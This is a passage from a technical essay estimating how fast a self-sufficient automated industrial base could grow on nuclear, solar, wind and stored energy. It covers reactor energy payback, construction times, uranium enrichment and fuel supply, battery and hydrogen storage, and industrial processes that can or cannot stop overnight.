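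As the base grows, wind becomes a supplement to solar, because good wind sites run short while sunny land is still plentiful. Wind would still help at night and in winter, when a solar-powered base would otherwise need more storage. In Binder's model of a whole automated economy, a wind-only grid at 2023 costs allows growth of 0.57 per year, close to the 0.61 for solar power without storage.

Coal is the only one of these sources that could be the main supply through many doublings. A coal plant quickly generates as much energy as it took to build, runs day and night, and needs no magnets or single-crystal blades. A base that relied on coal would have to double its mining capacity with each doubling, and people would have to tolerate the emissions or be unable to stop them. Gas could be the main supply for fewer doublings, provided the base could make its own turbines.

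## Nuclear fission

A nuclear reactor runs day and night on a site of a few square kilometres. Reactors worldwide had an average capacity factor of 83.7% in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). At that rate, a gigawatt of nuclear capacity produces as much electricity in a year as five or six gigawatts of solar panels. Generating that much electricity at the yields given earlier would take about 84 square kilometres of solar farm or 840 of wind farm.

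Reactors also need very little fuel. It comes as ceramic pellets about a centimetre across, and one pellet holds as much energy as a tonne of coal, according to the Center for Sustainable Systems' *Nuclear Energy Factsheet* (2025). A one-gigawatt reactor takes about 24 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, while a coal plant with the same output burns some three million tonnes of coal. Ten years of nuclear fuel takes up less than 30 cubic metres, so a base could stockpile it. A reactor has to stop every year or two for refuelling, and it needs power for cooling after it shuts down, so a base with only one reactor would need another power source.

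A reactor probably takes at most half a year to generate as much energy as was used to build it. But construction currently takes at least five years, which limits growth more than the time needed to recover the energy.

### Energy payback time

The World Nuclear Association's *Energy Return on Investment* estimates that a one-gigawatt plant takes 23 petajoules (PJ) of primary energy over 60 years and produces 1,620 PJ of electricity.

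| Stage | Primary energy over 60 years (PJ) |
|---|---|
| Building the plant | 3.0 |
| Mining and milling uranium | 3.8 |
| Converting uranium to a gas | 2.6 |
| Enrichment | 3.8 |
| Making the fuel | 1.5 |
| Running the plant | 5.2 |
| Waste storage and transport | 2.3 |
| Dismantling | 0.9 |

The four fuel stages account for about half of the total energy input, the same share as in *Re-examining the Role of Nuclear Fusion in a Renewables-Based Energy Mix* (2021). The base supplies most of the energy for these stages year by year while the reactor runs, so that energy is not part of the initial investment.

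The World Nuclear Association counts 3.1 PJ for building the plant and enriching its first load of fuel. Dividing this by a yearly output of 27 PJ gives an energy payback time of about six weeks. Mining, converting and fabricating the first load would add roughly 0.3 PJ, and running the plant and supplying it with new fuel would take another 0.3 PJ a year. Including these two amounts raises the payback time to nearly seven weeks.

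The energy needed for construction is the least certain part of this estimate. The steel and concrete in four reactor designs account for 2.2 to 3.2 PJ per gigawatt, but counting materials leaves out much of the work of making pumps, valves and instruments. *Life cycle energy and greenhouse gas emissions of nuclear energy* (Lenzen, 2008) reviews nine estimates based on input-output tables for pressurised water reactors, the most common type. They average 12.7 PJ per gigawatt, which gives a payback time of about half a year. Many of the studies are old, but they use much the same system boundary as Binder's 1.6 years for solar power, so half a year is the better figure for comparing the two. This figure compares primary energy input with electricity output, so the payback time would be somewhat shorter if both were measured as delivered electricity.

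Recent work on emissions suggests that the industry's estimate of lifetime energy use, 1.4% of a plant's output, is too low. *Climate and environmental impact of nuclear power* (Pistner, Englert and colleagues, 2026) finds that most supply chains emit the equivalent of 5 to 15 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Uranium mining is usually the largest source, followed by the power plant, then enrichment and conversion. If all the emissions came from burning diesel, which emits about 70 grams per megajoule, the energy used would equal 2 to 6% of the plant's output, leaving at least 94% for other uses.

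### Why published figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from enrichment. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through about a thousand stages of porous barriers. Centrifuges spin the gas in rapidly rotating cylinders and need only about ten stages.

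Engineers measure the work of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). Gaseous diffusion takes roughly 2,400 to 3,000 kWh per SWU, and modern centrifuges take about 50 kWh. A one-gigawatt reactor needs about 115,000 SWU a year. Enriching its fuel by diffusion therefore uses at least 3.7% of the electricity it generates, while centrifuges use less than 0.1%.

The studies Lenzen reviewed put the lifetime energy input at an average of 0.2 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity, with a range of 0.1 to 0.3. Lenzen found that the enrichment method explained more of this variation than any other factor. In 2002, 40% of enrichment plants still used diffusion. Centrifuges have since replaced it, but the Center for Sustainable Systems gave the same range in 2025.

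Uranium, like copper, takes more energy to mine from poorer ore. The World Nuclear Association reports that the Ranger mine in Australia used 322 GJ per tonne of uranium, from ore with 0.26% uranium. If energy use rose in proportion to the amount of rock, ore of 0.01% would take 26 times as much. Mining would then use 6% of a reactor's output, and the seven-week payback time would rise to about three months. Actual mines can use less energy than this, as Rössing in Namibia does. It works ore of 0.02% and uses 770 GJ per tonne, less than a fifth of the proportional estimate.

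The highest published figures come from Jan Willem Storm van Leeuwen and Philip Smith. Their method predicts that the Rössing mine uses 69 PJ a year, more than all of Namibia, but its reported use is about 1 PJ. To estimate the energy used in reactor construction, they multiply the total cost by the economy's average energy use per dollar. Lenzen rejects this because much of the cost is interest, licensing, insurance and legal fees, which take little energy.

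### Construction time and growth

Reactors that started up in 2025 took between 5 and 14 years to build. The World Nuclear Association gives 62 months for Zhangzhou 2 in China and 163 months for Rajasthan 7 in India. The seven reactors that started up in 2024 took an average of 9.6 years, according to WISE International (2025), which campaigns against nuclear power.

If a base uses the energy evenly during construction, the average lag τ is half the construction time. The table gives solutions to λT·exp(λτ) = 1, the growth equation for a base that reinvests all its output, for energy payback times T of seven weeks and half a year. Times in the table are in years.

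| Example | Construction time | Average lag | Doubling time, T = 0.13 | Doubling time, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (Zhangzhou 2) | 5.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Typical (2024 average) | 9.6 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Slow (Rajasthan 7) | 13.6 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Without a lag, capacity would double in about one month with the shorter payback time and four months with the longer one. With the fast build, doubling takes at least ten months in either case. Even a reactor that took almost no energy to build would give the base no power for five years.

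Using the average lag overstates growth, and the error is larger for projects this long. If the base spends energy evenly over a construction time D, the exact growth rate is

λ = ln(1 + D/T) ÷ D

With a payback time of half a year, the doubling times become 1.5, 2.2 and 2.8 years. Before counting storage, solar power with a payback time of 1.6 years and a lag of half a year could double in about 1.4 years, slightly faster than the fast nuclear build despite solar's longer payback time.

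Such rapid nuclear growth would also require far more capacity under construction than in operation. For every gigawatt in operation, the base would be building D/T gigawatts, or about 10 for the fast build and 19 for the typical one. The world now has about 60 reactors under construction and more than 400 in operation. In 2025, new reactors added 3 GW and closures removed 3 GW, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

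An automated base could probably build reactors faster. The World Nuclear Association links China's short construction times to building standard designs in series, and in the 1990s Japan built two large reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in little more than three years each. Robots could work all night, and a base without regulators would not wait for permits. If the base could finish a reactor in a year, a payback time of half a year would allow it to double its capacity in under eight months. But no one has shown that a large reactor can be built in a year. Concrete needs time to harden, thick welds need slow heating and inspection, and many tests must be done in sequence.

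### Pearce's argument about rapid expansion

The best-known case against rapid nuclear growth is based on energy payback time rather than construction time. In *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, Pearce (2008) calculated that nuclear power would have to grow by 10.5% a year to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand between 2010 and 2050. His growth limit of 10% a year assumes a payback time of ten years.

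The ten-year payback time comes from a very wide range of estimates. Pearce cites a 1985 analysis by Storm van Leeuwen, which gives 1.5 to 12 years for Europe and 5.5 to 92 years for the United States, for ore with a grade of 0.1%. He chose ten years as a high value for Europe and a low one for the United States, which at the time enriched uranium only by diffusion.

His payback time also includes the energy for fuel, waste and dismantling over the plant's whole life. This makes the limit on growth too strict, because a new reactor can start without the uranium for its fortieth year. With the World Nuclear Association's figures, including this lifetime energy raises the payback time from 0.13 to 0.85 years. With Lenzen's average and a 35-year life, the same method gives seven years. Much of the ten-year figure could therefore come from the method of counting.

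With a payback time of half a year and an average lag of 4.8 years, growth of 10.5% a year would take only about 8% of the fleet's output. Energy does limit growth, but only at rates far above the one Pearce considered. The World Nuclear Association's reply to the high energy estimates explicitly leaves out the effect of rapid expansion, so it does not settle the growth question by itself. Pearce's later paper, *Limitations of Nuclear Power as a Sustainable Energy Source*, recommends switching to centrifuges, which the industry has since done.

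Pearce's limit on ore grade is better supported. He reports that mining and milling would use as much energy as the reactor supplies if the ore contained only 8 parts per million of uranium. Scaling up the Ranger mine's energy use in proportion to the amount of rock gives a similar limit of about 6 parts per million. Ordinary rock contains 1 to 5 parts per million, so a base with today's reactors could not run on it. Rössing's ore, at 200 parts per million, is well above the limit.

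### What a base would have to make

A self-sufficient nuclear base would need a long chain of specialised plants, though few of them use much energy. A one-gigawatt reactor needs about a million tonnes of ore a year at Rössing's grade. Some mines avoid digging by pumping acid or alkali through the ore underground and drawing the dissolved uranium to the surface.

A conversion plant then combines the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. This takes about half a tonne of hydrogen fluoride per tonne of uranium, or 100 tonnes a year per reactor. Solar cell factories also need hydrogen fluoride, so one hydrogen fluoride plant could supply both.

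Centrifuges are harder to make. Their rotors are thin cylinders of carbon fibre or high-strength steel that spin faster than the speed of sound, and a small imbalance can destroy them. If each machine provides 50 to 100 SWU a year, a reactor needs 1,150 to 2,300 of them. The first load of fuel takes 200,000 SWU, more than a year and a half of normal supply. A fleet that doubles every 18 months would therefore need almost twice as many centrifuges per operating reactor as a fleet of constant size.

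A base short of centrifuges could make the same amount of fuel with less separation work if it had more natural uranium. In Lenzen's example, 10 kg of fuel takes either 100 kg of natural uranium and 62 separative work units (SWU) or 83 kg and 76 SWU. The first option leaves more uranium-235 in the waste.

The fuel factory presses enriched uranium oxide into pellets, bakes them and seals them in tubes about four metres long. The tubes are made of a zirconium alloy because zirconium absorbs few neutrons. Zirconium ore also contains hafnium, which absorbs many, and the two metals are so alike chemically that separating them takes a dedicated plant.

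The pressure vessel may be the hardest part to make. In a large reactor it is a steel cylinder more than four metres wide, with walls about 20 centimetres thick. Manufacturers forge its rings from ingots that can weigh several hundred tonnes, using presses that exert about 14,000 tonnes of force or more. Only a few forges, mostly in Japan, China, South Korea and Russia, can make the largest pieces. Manufacturers can instead weld a vessel from smaller pieces, but this adds seams that need inspection and that radiation can weaken.

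Heavy water reactors need neither the centrifuges nor the large vessel. Their water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs fewer neutrons, so they can run on natural uranium. Many small zirconium-alloy tubes hold the pressure instead of one thick cylinder. Lenzen gives a construction energy of about 21.6 PJ per gigawatt, which implies that a reactor takes about 0.8 years to produce as much energy as was used to build it. Heavy water needs its own separation plant, since only about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium. Rajasthan 7, a heavy water reactor, was slow to build despite its simpler parts.

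### Breeder reactors and the supply of fuel

Ordinary reactors use less than 1% of the uranium that miners extract. Breeder reactors can use most of it by turning uranium-238, the common isotope, into plutonium. A fast breeder makes about 1.2 new fissile atoms for each one it uses, according to Lenzen, while a pressurised water reactor makes 0.55. (Fissile atoms are those that can sustain a chain reaction.)

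The surplus can start another breeder. If the base uses each surplus as soon as it is available, the fuel doubling time is

fuel doubling time = 0.693 × M ÷ [(B − 1) × m]

Here B is the number of new fissile atoms per atom used, and m is the mass of fissile material used in a year. M is the fissile material needed per reactor, including what is in cooling ponds and reprocessing plants. A one-gigawatt breeder might use 0.8 tonnes a year and need 6 tonnes in total. With B at 1.2, its surplus is 0.16 tonnes a year, and the fuel doubling time is

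0.693 × 6 ÷ 0.16 = 26 years

Raising B to 1.4 would halve this to 13 years. That is still more than four times the slowest doubling time that construction alone would allow, so a fleet that relied on its own plutonium would be short of fuel from the beginning. Plutonium from ordinary reactors helps little, because each makes only about 0.3 tonnes a year, and one breeder would need 20 years of one reactor's output.

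A base running ordinary reactors on mined uranium would reach the fuel limit later. Known uranium resources are about 8 million tonnes, including expensive ore. A one-gigawatt reactor that uses 195 tonnes a year needs 11,700 tonnes over a 60-year life, so the known uranium could supply about 680 such reactors, less than twice the present world fleet.

A fast-growing base could build many more reactors before the uranium ran out, because most of them would be new and would have used little fuel. Starting from one gigawatt and doubling every 18 months, it would reach roughly 10,000 gigawatts and use 8 million tonnes of uranium in about 20 years. Growth would be limited by construction until then and by the fuel supply afterwards.

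Before reaching that point, the base could use enriched uranium to start breeders. A one-gigawatt breeder needs 6 tonnes of uranium-235 to start, which takes about 1,300 tonnes of natural uranium to obtain, so the known resources could start some 6,000 of them. These could then run on leftover uranium-238 for a very long time, if reprocessing worked well. But breeders are slow to build. India's prototype has been under construction for more than ten years, according to the World Nuclear Association, though Russia has run two large fast reactors at Beloyarsk for years.

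### Small reactors

Developers of small reactors hope to shorten construction by making most of the plant in a factory. Their smaller reactor vessels can also be made in smaller forges. The first modern examples were slow to build, however. Russia's floating plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, has two 35 MW reactors and first supplied power in 2019, more than 12 years after work began. China's helium-cooled 210 MW HTR-PM reached the grid in 2021, nine years after construction began. Construction of China's 125 MW Linglong One began in 2021, with start-up planned for 2026.

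Small reactors can power remote industry for decades. Three 12 MW units at Bilibino, in the Russian Arctic, ran for about 50 years on an isolated grid that also supplied mines, and closed in 2025.

Several newer reactor designs have passed regulatory milestones but have not produced power. American regulators approved NuScale's 77 MW design in May 2025 and finished their safety review of TerraPower's 345 MW sodium-cooled plant that December. In April 2025, Canada licensed construction of a 300 MW BWRX-300 at Darlington, Ontario.

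Microreactors, which typically produce less than about 20 MW, have a more limited operating record. The US Army ran several small reactors at remote bases in the 1960s, and in 2018 NASA and the US Department of Energy tested a prototype space reactor that produced a few kilowatts of heat. In 2025 the department set a goal of having at least three new test reactors sustain a chain reaction by July 2026. Sustaining a chain reaction at low power is much easier than supplying a factory with energy for years.

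Many of these designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20%, known as HALEU, which is in short supply. Russia has been the main commercial source. The American company Centrus runs a demonstration plant in Ohio with 16 centrifuges and a capacity of about 900 kg a year. The Department of Energy has projected a need for more than 40 tonnes by 2030, which would take that plant alone over 44 years to produce.

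Producing a kilogram of HALEU enriched to just under 20% takes about 42 kg of natural uranium and 41 separative work units (SWU), which require roughly 2 MWh of electricity in modern centrifuges. A reactor could generate several hundred times that much electricity from the fuel. A base that needed HALEU for small reactors would have plenty of energy for enrichment, but it would first have to build the centrifuges.

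## Storage and interruptible production

A nuclear reactor produces steady power, but a base that runs on sun and wind must either store energy or stop production when supply falls short. Storage lengthens the energy payback time. At a desert site, enough lithium-ion batteries to run the factories all night would raise the payback time of solar power from about 1.3 years to 2. Stopping production leaves factories idle, so the base needs more of them for the same output.

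### Minutes, nights and weeks

Passing clouds and gusts change the output of a solar or wind farm within minutes. A battery that can carry the load for a quarter of an hour covers most of these changes, though the base also needs controls that keep voltage and frequency steady. The time that a store adds to the payback of a continuous supply is roughly

extra payback time = hours of storage × (energy to make the store ÷ energy it holds)

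A lithium-ion battery takes at least 300 times as much energy to make as it can hold. Making enough batteries to store a quarter of an hour of a power supply's output therefore takes at least 75 hours of that output, or about three days.

Nights are longer but regular. In winter at middle latitudes they last about 15 hours, and a battery that holds about 17 hours of supply can bridge them, according to Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run ‘close to 24/365’* (2025). The battery needs this margin because operators avoid fully charging or discharging it. By the formula above, 17 hours of lithium-ion storage adds seven months.

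Extra solar panels cannot replace battery storage. In *Harnessing the Sun*, which models solar power in 5,000 regions, a site without storage never covers more than about 47% of a constant load, even with a twenty-fold surplus of panels.

Cloudy or windless spells last for days or weeks, and at high latitudes there is little sun all winter. Batteries are impractical for gaps this long, because ten days of lithium-ion storage would add about eight years to the payback time. A base has to either cover the gaps with spare generators, fuel or hydrogen, or let production fall.

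### Energy to build the store

Charles Barnhart and Sally Benson of Stanford University introduced a measure for comparing storage in 2013. Energy stored on investment (ESOI) is the energy that a store delivers over its life divided by the energy used to make it:

ESOI = (number of cycles × depth of discharge × efficiency) ÷ (energy to make the store per unit of capacity)

Energy stored on invested (ESOI) is the energy a storage system delivers over its life divided by the energy needed to build it. An earlier calculation gave an ESOI of about 2 for lead-acid batteries, 10 for lithium-ion and 210 for pumped hydro, which pumps water uphill and lets it run back through a turbine. Lithium-ion has improved since then. Manufacturers now design the type used in most grid batteries to last 20 years, with an efficiency of 90%, according to pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from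 solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025). If such a battery is cycled once a day to a depth of 80%, and building it takes 300 units of energy per unit of capacity, its ESOI is about 18.

ESOI, like EROI, does not measure how quickly a system returns the energy used to build it. Binder's design for a fast-growing economy uses iron-air cells, which turn iron ore into metallic iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. The cells take only about 3.8 MJ to make per MJ of capacity, but they last one year. Over 365 cycles, their ESOI is about 96, less than half that of pumped hydro. However, pumped hydro takes about 26 times as much energy to build for the same capacity, and a growing base has to supply that energy at the start.

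| Store | Energy to build (MJ per MJ of capacity) | Round-trip efficiency | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion | 300–700 | 80–90% | 12–20 years |
| Pumped hydro | About 100 | About 80% | 50 years or more |
| Hydrogen in steel tanks | About 14–20 for the tanks | 35% | Decades |
| Iron-air, Binder's design | 3.8 | 55% | 1 year |

The hydrogen row is based on an assumed tank mass of 70 to 100 times the mass of the hydrogen stored. Electrolysers and turbines add to this mass, but their size depends on the power they handle, not on how long the store must supply it. Where the geology is suitable, storing hydrogen in a salt cavern takes far less steel than storing it in tanks.

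Pumped hydro also depends on the site. Storing 17 MWh takes about 12,500 tonnes of water and a drop of 500 metres. This is easy to provide for a one-megawatt system but hard to scale up to a thousand gigawatts. Even in Switzerland, the three largest pumped-storage plants hold only 0.13 TWh, or 1 to 6% of the country's projected winter imports (Beck 2026, *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*).

Binder's iron-air cell has been designed but not built. Its largest energy input is the first charge, which has to strip all the oxygen from the ore, while later charges only reverse the rusting. The catalyst that helps the cell take up oxygen has run for hundreds of hours in tests, but not for a year. If this catalyst fails, the design could still work with a simpler one, which would lower the efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

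### One megawatt in a desert

A load of 1 MW uses 24 MWh a day. Suppose the panels can power it directly for nine hours and a battery has to deliver the other 15 MWh. At 90% efficiency the battery needs 16.7 MWh of charge, so the panels have to produce 25.7 MWh a day. In a desert where each kilowatt of panels yields 1,900 kWh a year, or 5.2 kWh a day, this takes 4.9 MW of panels.

*Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), from the energy think tank Ember, reaches nearly the same result for an average day in Las Vegas, with 5 MW of panels and a 17 MWh battery. Clouds make a constant supply harder to maintain over a whole year. Using weather data from 2005 to 2023, Ember finds that 6 MW of panels with the same battery covers 97% of a constant load in Las Vegas and 99% in Muscat, Oman.

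In January 2025, Masdar, a state-owned company in the United Arab Emirates, announced the first gigawatt-scale project of this kind, with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW without interruption. The similar proportions support Ember's model, but an announced output is weaker evidence than a year of operation.

*Harnessing the Sun* estimates that supplying power for 99% of hours instead of 95% raises its cost by about a fifth, and that going from 99% to 100% can add three or four times that increase. The extra panels and batteries would sit unused for most of the year, so building them would also be a poor use of energy. A desert base would do better to stop some of its factories on the few worst days for solar power.

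Binder's 1.6-year energy payback for an average American solar farm implies that each kilowatt of panels takes about 2.5 MWh of delivered electricity to make and install. Five megawatts of panels take 12.3 GWh. Making the battery takes another 5.1 GWh, on the cautious assumption that every unit of energy used counts as a unit of electricity. The total is 17.4 GWh, or 2.0 years of the load's consumption at 8.76 GWh a year.

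With these panels, iron-air cells also give an energy payback time of about two years. They take almost no energy to make, but they are only 55% efficient, so the site needs 7 MW of panels instead of 5 MW. The choice between iron-air and lithium-ion matters only once panels become much lighter. If panels returned the energy used to make them in a few days, a 17-hour lithium-ion battery would still add seven months to the payback time, while iron-air cells would add less than three days.

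Battery production would also have to grow as fast as panel production. According to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026), new battery storage reached 307 GWh in 2025 and will probably reach 459 GWh in 2026. At Masdar's ratio of storage to continuous power, the 2026 figure is enough for 24 GW. The 703 GW of panels that factories made in 2024 could supply about 135 GW in a desert, so a base that copied today's industry would run short of batteries long before it ran short of panels. Lithium need not limit battery production, because manufacturers have begun to sell sodium-ion batteries, which contain no lithium.

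### One megawatt in Central Europe

A good Central European site yields about 1,150 kWh a year per kilowatt of panels, so 7.6 MW of panels produce as much energy in a year as a constant 1 MW load uses. But the best month can yield five times as much as the worst. If the worst month yields 30% of the average, the base needs about 27 MW of panels to meet its needs that month, and more than two-thirds of the year's output is wasted. Even then, a week of thick cloud would stop the factories. Ember's smaller system, with 6 MW of panels and 17 MWh of batteries, covers 62% of a constant 1 MW load in Birmingham, England.

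Hydrogen reduces the number of panels. Suppose a fifth of the year's electricity comes from hydrogen that the base made in summer. At a round-trip efficiency of 35%, the panels have to produce

8.76 × (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 0.35) = 12.0 GWh

Including battery losses, this takes about 11 MW. The base must store about 95 tonnes of hydrogen for each megawatt of load. Making steel tanks for that much hydrogen would take about three years of the site's entire output, so the design depends on a salt cavern.

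Wind helps more because it blows hardest in winter. If wind provides four-fifths of the energy and sun a fifth, and 15% of the supply passes through hydrogen, supplying 1 MW takes about 4.3 MW of wind turbines and 2 MW of solar panels. The table compares the designs. Its payback times are measured in delivered electricity and leave out the electrolysers, caverns and turbines used for hydrogen.

| Design for 1 MW | Generators | Storage | Payback time (years) |
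|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, daytime production only | 4.6 MW solar | None | 1.3 |
| Desert, lithium-ion | 5 MW solar | 17 MWh | 2.0 |
| Desert, iron-air | 7 MW solar | 17 MWh | 2.0 |
| Central Europe, panels sized for winter | 27 MW solar | 18 MWh | 8 |
| Central Europe, solar and hydrogen | 11 MW solar | 17 MWh, 95 t hydrogen | 3.7 |
| Central Europe, wind, solar and hydrogen | 4.3 MW wind, 2 MW solar | 4 MWh, 70 t hydrogen | 1.5–2.4 |

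The lower value for wind uses the ten-month payback given earlier for turbines at average European sites. The upper value doubles that payback because it was calculated with a narrower boundary than Binder's solar figure. With either value, a windy northern base could keep up with a sunny southern one until it ran out of good wind sites.

A base with access to fuel can avoid seasonal storage. *Solar and batteries can power the world* (Brown, 2026) models constant demand where people live, with 90% of the electricity from sun and batteries and 10% from a stored fuel. A 1 MW load would then burn about 176,000 litres of diesel a year in a 50% efficient generator. Brown finds that northern regions struggle to replace the last 1 to 5% because their winters are dark, and that adding wind lowers their costs.

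IEA PVPS's *Firm Power Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that a grid can do without seasonal storage if it has enough spare wind and solar capacity and a small amount of fuel-burning backup. It calls the spare capacity "implicit storage" because surplus generators reduce the need for batteries. But most of its studies minimize cost, which is an imperfect guide to the energy needed to build a system. Even a cheap spare panel has to replace the energy used to make it.

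### Beck's low returns

Beck, a physicist at the University of Bern, is much more pessimistic about weather-dependent power. His benchmark is a Central European system with 80% wind and 20% solar. He compares the electricity that the panels generate over their lifetime with the primary energy needed to build and maintain both the panels and their share of the storage. He uses energy accounting rather than an hour-by-hour simulation.

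| System | EROI |
|---|---|
| No firming | 10.7–16.0 |
| 1 hour of batteries | 7.1–12.5 |
| 24 hours of batteries | 0.7–2.3 |
| Seasonal hydrogen | 3.4–7.7 |
| Backup from pipeline gas | 1.2–2.6 |

A solar-powered base with an EROI of about 1 could barely replace its own equipment. The estimate that a day's worth of batteries cuts the EROI that low is based on 24 hours at the panels' rated power, not the load, so each kilowatt of panels comes with 24 kWh of batteries. At a Central European site, a kilowatt of panels produces about 3.2 kWh on an average day, so these batteries could hold more than a week of output. Masdar's design has 3.7 kWh of batteries per kilowatt of panels, less than a sixth as much.

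Beck's other assumptions matter less. He assumes that batteries take 0.3 to 0.7 MWh to make per kWh of capacity and last 12 to 15 years, so the system needs two or more sets over the panels' 30-year life. Masdar's plant would deliver about 50 MWh per kilowatt of panels over those 30 years. With Beck's values for utility-scale panels and for batteries, the plant's EROI would be between 5.4 and 10.8. If the batteries lasted 20 years, it would be between 7.5 and 12.2.

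These results may still be somewhat high. Beck counts 2.0 to 2.2 MWh of primary energy per kilowatt of new solar farm, but notes that studies with a wider boundary find around 3.5 to 4.0 MWh. With the higher figures and 20-year batteries, the EROI of the desert plant would be roughly 6 to 9. That is well below the return without storage, but it leaves more than 80% of the output for other uses. The 24-hour result therefore does not apply to a sunny site.

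For long gaps, Beck's argument is stronger, though he seems to overestimate the number of generators that hydrogen storage requires. When a fifth of the electricity passes through hydrogen, he adds 1.43 times the original number of generators, but a simple energy balance requires only 0.37 times as many. Most of the difference arises because he assumes that only half of the added output can go into hydrogen and doesn't count the other half. Some of that other half would arrive during shortages, when the base could use it directly. His figures also look too low in one respect, because they leave out all the energy for building electrolysers, caverns and pipelines.

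His figures for gas are low because he counts the energy in the fuel as an investment. This makes sense for judging how much gas a system burns, but it is less useful for a base with its own gas field, which doesn't have to make the gas from electricity.

### Processes that can stop every night

A process that can stop when solar power is unavailable does not need energy storage. An electric arc furnace melts steel in batches of about an hour and can stand idle for hours or days between them, though its lining loses heat, which is the main drawback. Steelmakers stop their furnaces when electricity is expensive. Lech-Stahlwerke in Bavaria, for example, did so in March 2022 because of high prices.

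Electrolysers can also stop, though less freely than their makers once claimed. Some types change their output within seconds. The alkaline type, the most common in large plants, is hard to run safely at low power because hydrogen leaks into the oxygen and can form an explosive mixture. At Sinopec's 260 MW plant in Kuqa, in western China, operators reportedly found in 2023 that the machines could not run safely below about half of their rated power, although the expected minimum was 30%. A plant with many units can avoid this problem by switching some off and running the rest at higher power. But frequent stops wear out the electrodes, and repairs take labour and material.

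Together these two processes use 3.2 of the 3.7 MWh of electricity needed per tonne of hydrogen-based steel. The shaft furnace between them has to keep running, so it needs stored hydrogen for the night. A plant that makes one tonne of steel an hour uses about 800 kg of hydrogen in 15 hours. Steel tanks for that amount would weigh 57 to 81 tonnes, or about three days of the plant's production. The tanks would be a far smaller investment than batteries to run the electrolysers overnight.

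### Processes that have to stay hot

If an aluminium smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the molten electrolyte and metal in its cells start to freeze. Restarting a frozen cell requires digging out the solid metal and often replacing a cracked lining. On 1 December 2016, a transmission fault cut power to the Portland smelter in Australia for more than five hours. Metal solidified in the cells, and the smelter lost most of its output for months. The state and federal governments provided more than A$200 million to keep it open.

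Aluminium smelters can vary their power use a little without stopping. TRIMET, a German producer, fitted cells in Essen with heat exchangers that keep in more heat when the current is low and let out more when it is high. It aims to vary the cells' power use by about a quarter in either direction. A solar-powered smelter with such cells could run slowly at night and fast at noon, but it would still need batteries for most of its night-time load.

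The Siemens process for pure silicon is also poorly suited to solar power. If the power fails for more than a short time, the hot silicon rods cool unevenly and can crack or fall over. Workers then have to open the reactor, clear it and start again with new thin rods, which need special equipment to heat because pure silicon hardly conducts electricity when cold. The broken silicon is still usable, so the main loss is time. In August 2022, when drought cut hydropower in Sichuan, the Chinese province ordered factories, including silicon producers, to stop for days.

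The stronger reason for a base to choose the fluidised bed is that it needs less night-time storage. It must stay hot too, but it uses about a fifth as much electricity per kilogram, so it needs only about a fifth as much storage.

Cement kilns tolerate long stops better than frequent ones. A hot kiln sags under its own weight if it stops turning, so a backup motor must take over within minutes of a power failure. Restarting after a full stop takes a day or more of slow warming to protect the brick lining. Stopping every night would waste fuel and ruin the bricks, but a single stop of several months does little harm by comparison. Authorities in northern China have for years ordered kilns to close for part of the winter. Clinker, the material a kiln produces, keeps well under a roof, so a base could make its winter supply in summer. The mills that grind clinker into cement can run whenever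 there is power.

### Idle factories and growth

A machine that runs only on direct desert sunlight uses its full capacity about 22% of the time, so the base needs 4.6 machines to match one that runs continuously. Whether this is better than adding batteries depends on how much energy the machines take to build. Supplying a constant 1 MW with lithium-ion batteries takes about 6 GWh more than supplying the same energy only by day. Spread over the 3.6 extra machines, this is 1.7 GWh each, or ten weeks of electricity for a 1 MW machine running continuously. The base grows faster by leaving machines idle at night if each takes less energy than this to build, and by adding batteries if each takes more.

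Electrolysers pass this test easily. Even if a plant contained 20 kg of equipment per kilowatt and each kilogram took 50 MJ to make, the plant would use as much energy in 12 days as it took to make the equipment. Binder's aluminium cell would also pass, at 16 days, if it could withstand a night without power. His factory for silicon power devices takes 151 days and should run around the clock. So, probably, should computers and other equipment that takes a lot of energy to make but little to run.

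Multiplying b, the time a factory takes to handle as much energy as went into building it, by 4.6 in Binder's growth equation gives an estimate of how daytime-only running affects a whole base. If b is one month with continuous running, a desert base that reinvests everything doubles in 1.1 years on daytime power and 1.4 years with batteries. If b is half a year, both designs take about 1.7 years. These figures leave out lag and are based on every process being able to stop. Some can't, so a real base would need a mixture of daytime-only and battery-backed production.

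A base in Central Europe could avoid storing hydrogen for the winter by building 50% more factories, running them all in summer and closing most of them in winter. It would need about 8 MW of panels per megawatt of average load, compared with 11 MW with hydrogen storage, and its payback time would be about 2.8 years instead of at least 3.7. By the same reasoning as for nights, closing for the winter is better than storing hydrogen for any factory that takes less energy to build than it uses in about 1.8 years. Winter solar power would go first to smelters and other plants that must stay hot.

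## Captive power plants and isolated industrial grids

Many factories that need power day and night already generate their own. About half of the world's new aluminium comes from smelters with captive power plants, which an industrial user builds and owns mainly to supply itself. Some of these plants work in island operation, on a local grid with no connection to a larger one, as a self-powered base would have to.

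### How much power industry makes for itself

*Different technology packages for aluminium smelters worldwide* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveys 249 smelters that make 98% of the world's new aluminium. Smelters with fossil-fuelled captive plants made 49% of it in 2021, up from 37% in 2012. Coal plants accounted for 85% of the captive capacity. Wood Mackenzie's *How aluminium smelters are weathering energy market volatility* similarly reports that 53% of producers are exposed to fossil fuel prices through dedicated power plants.

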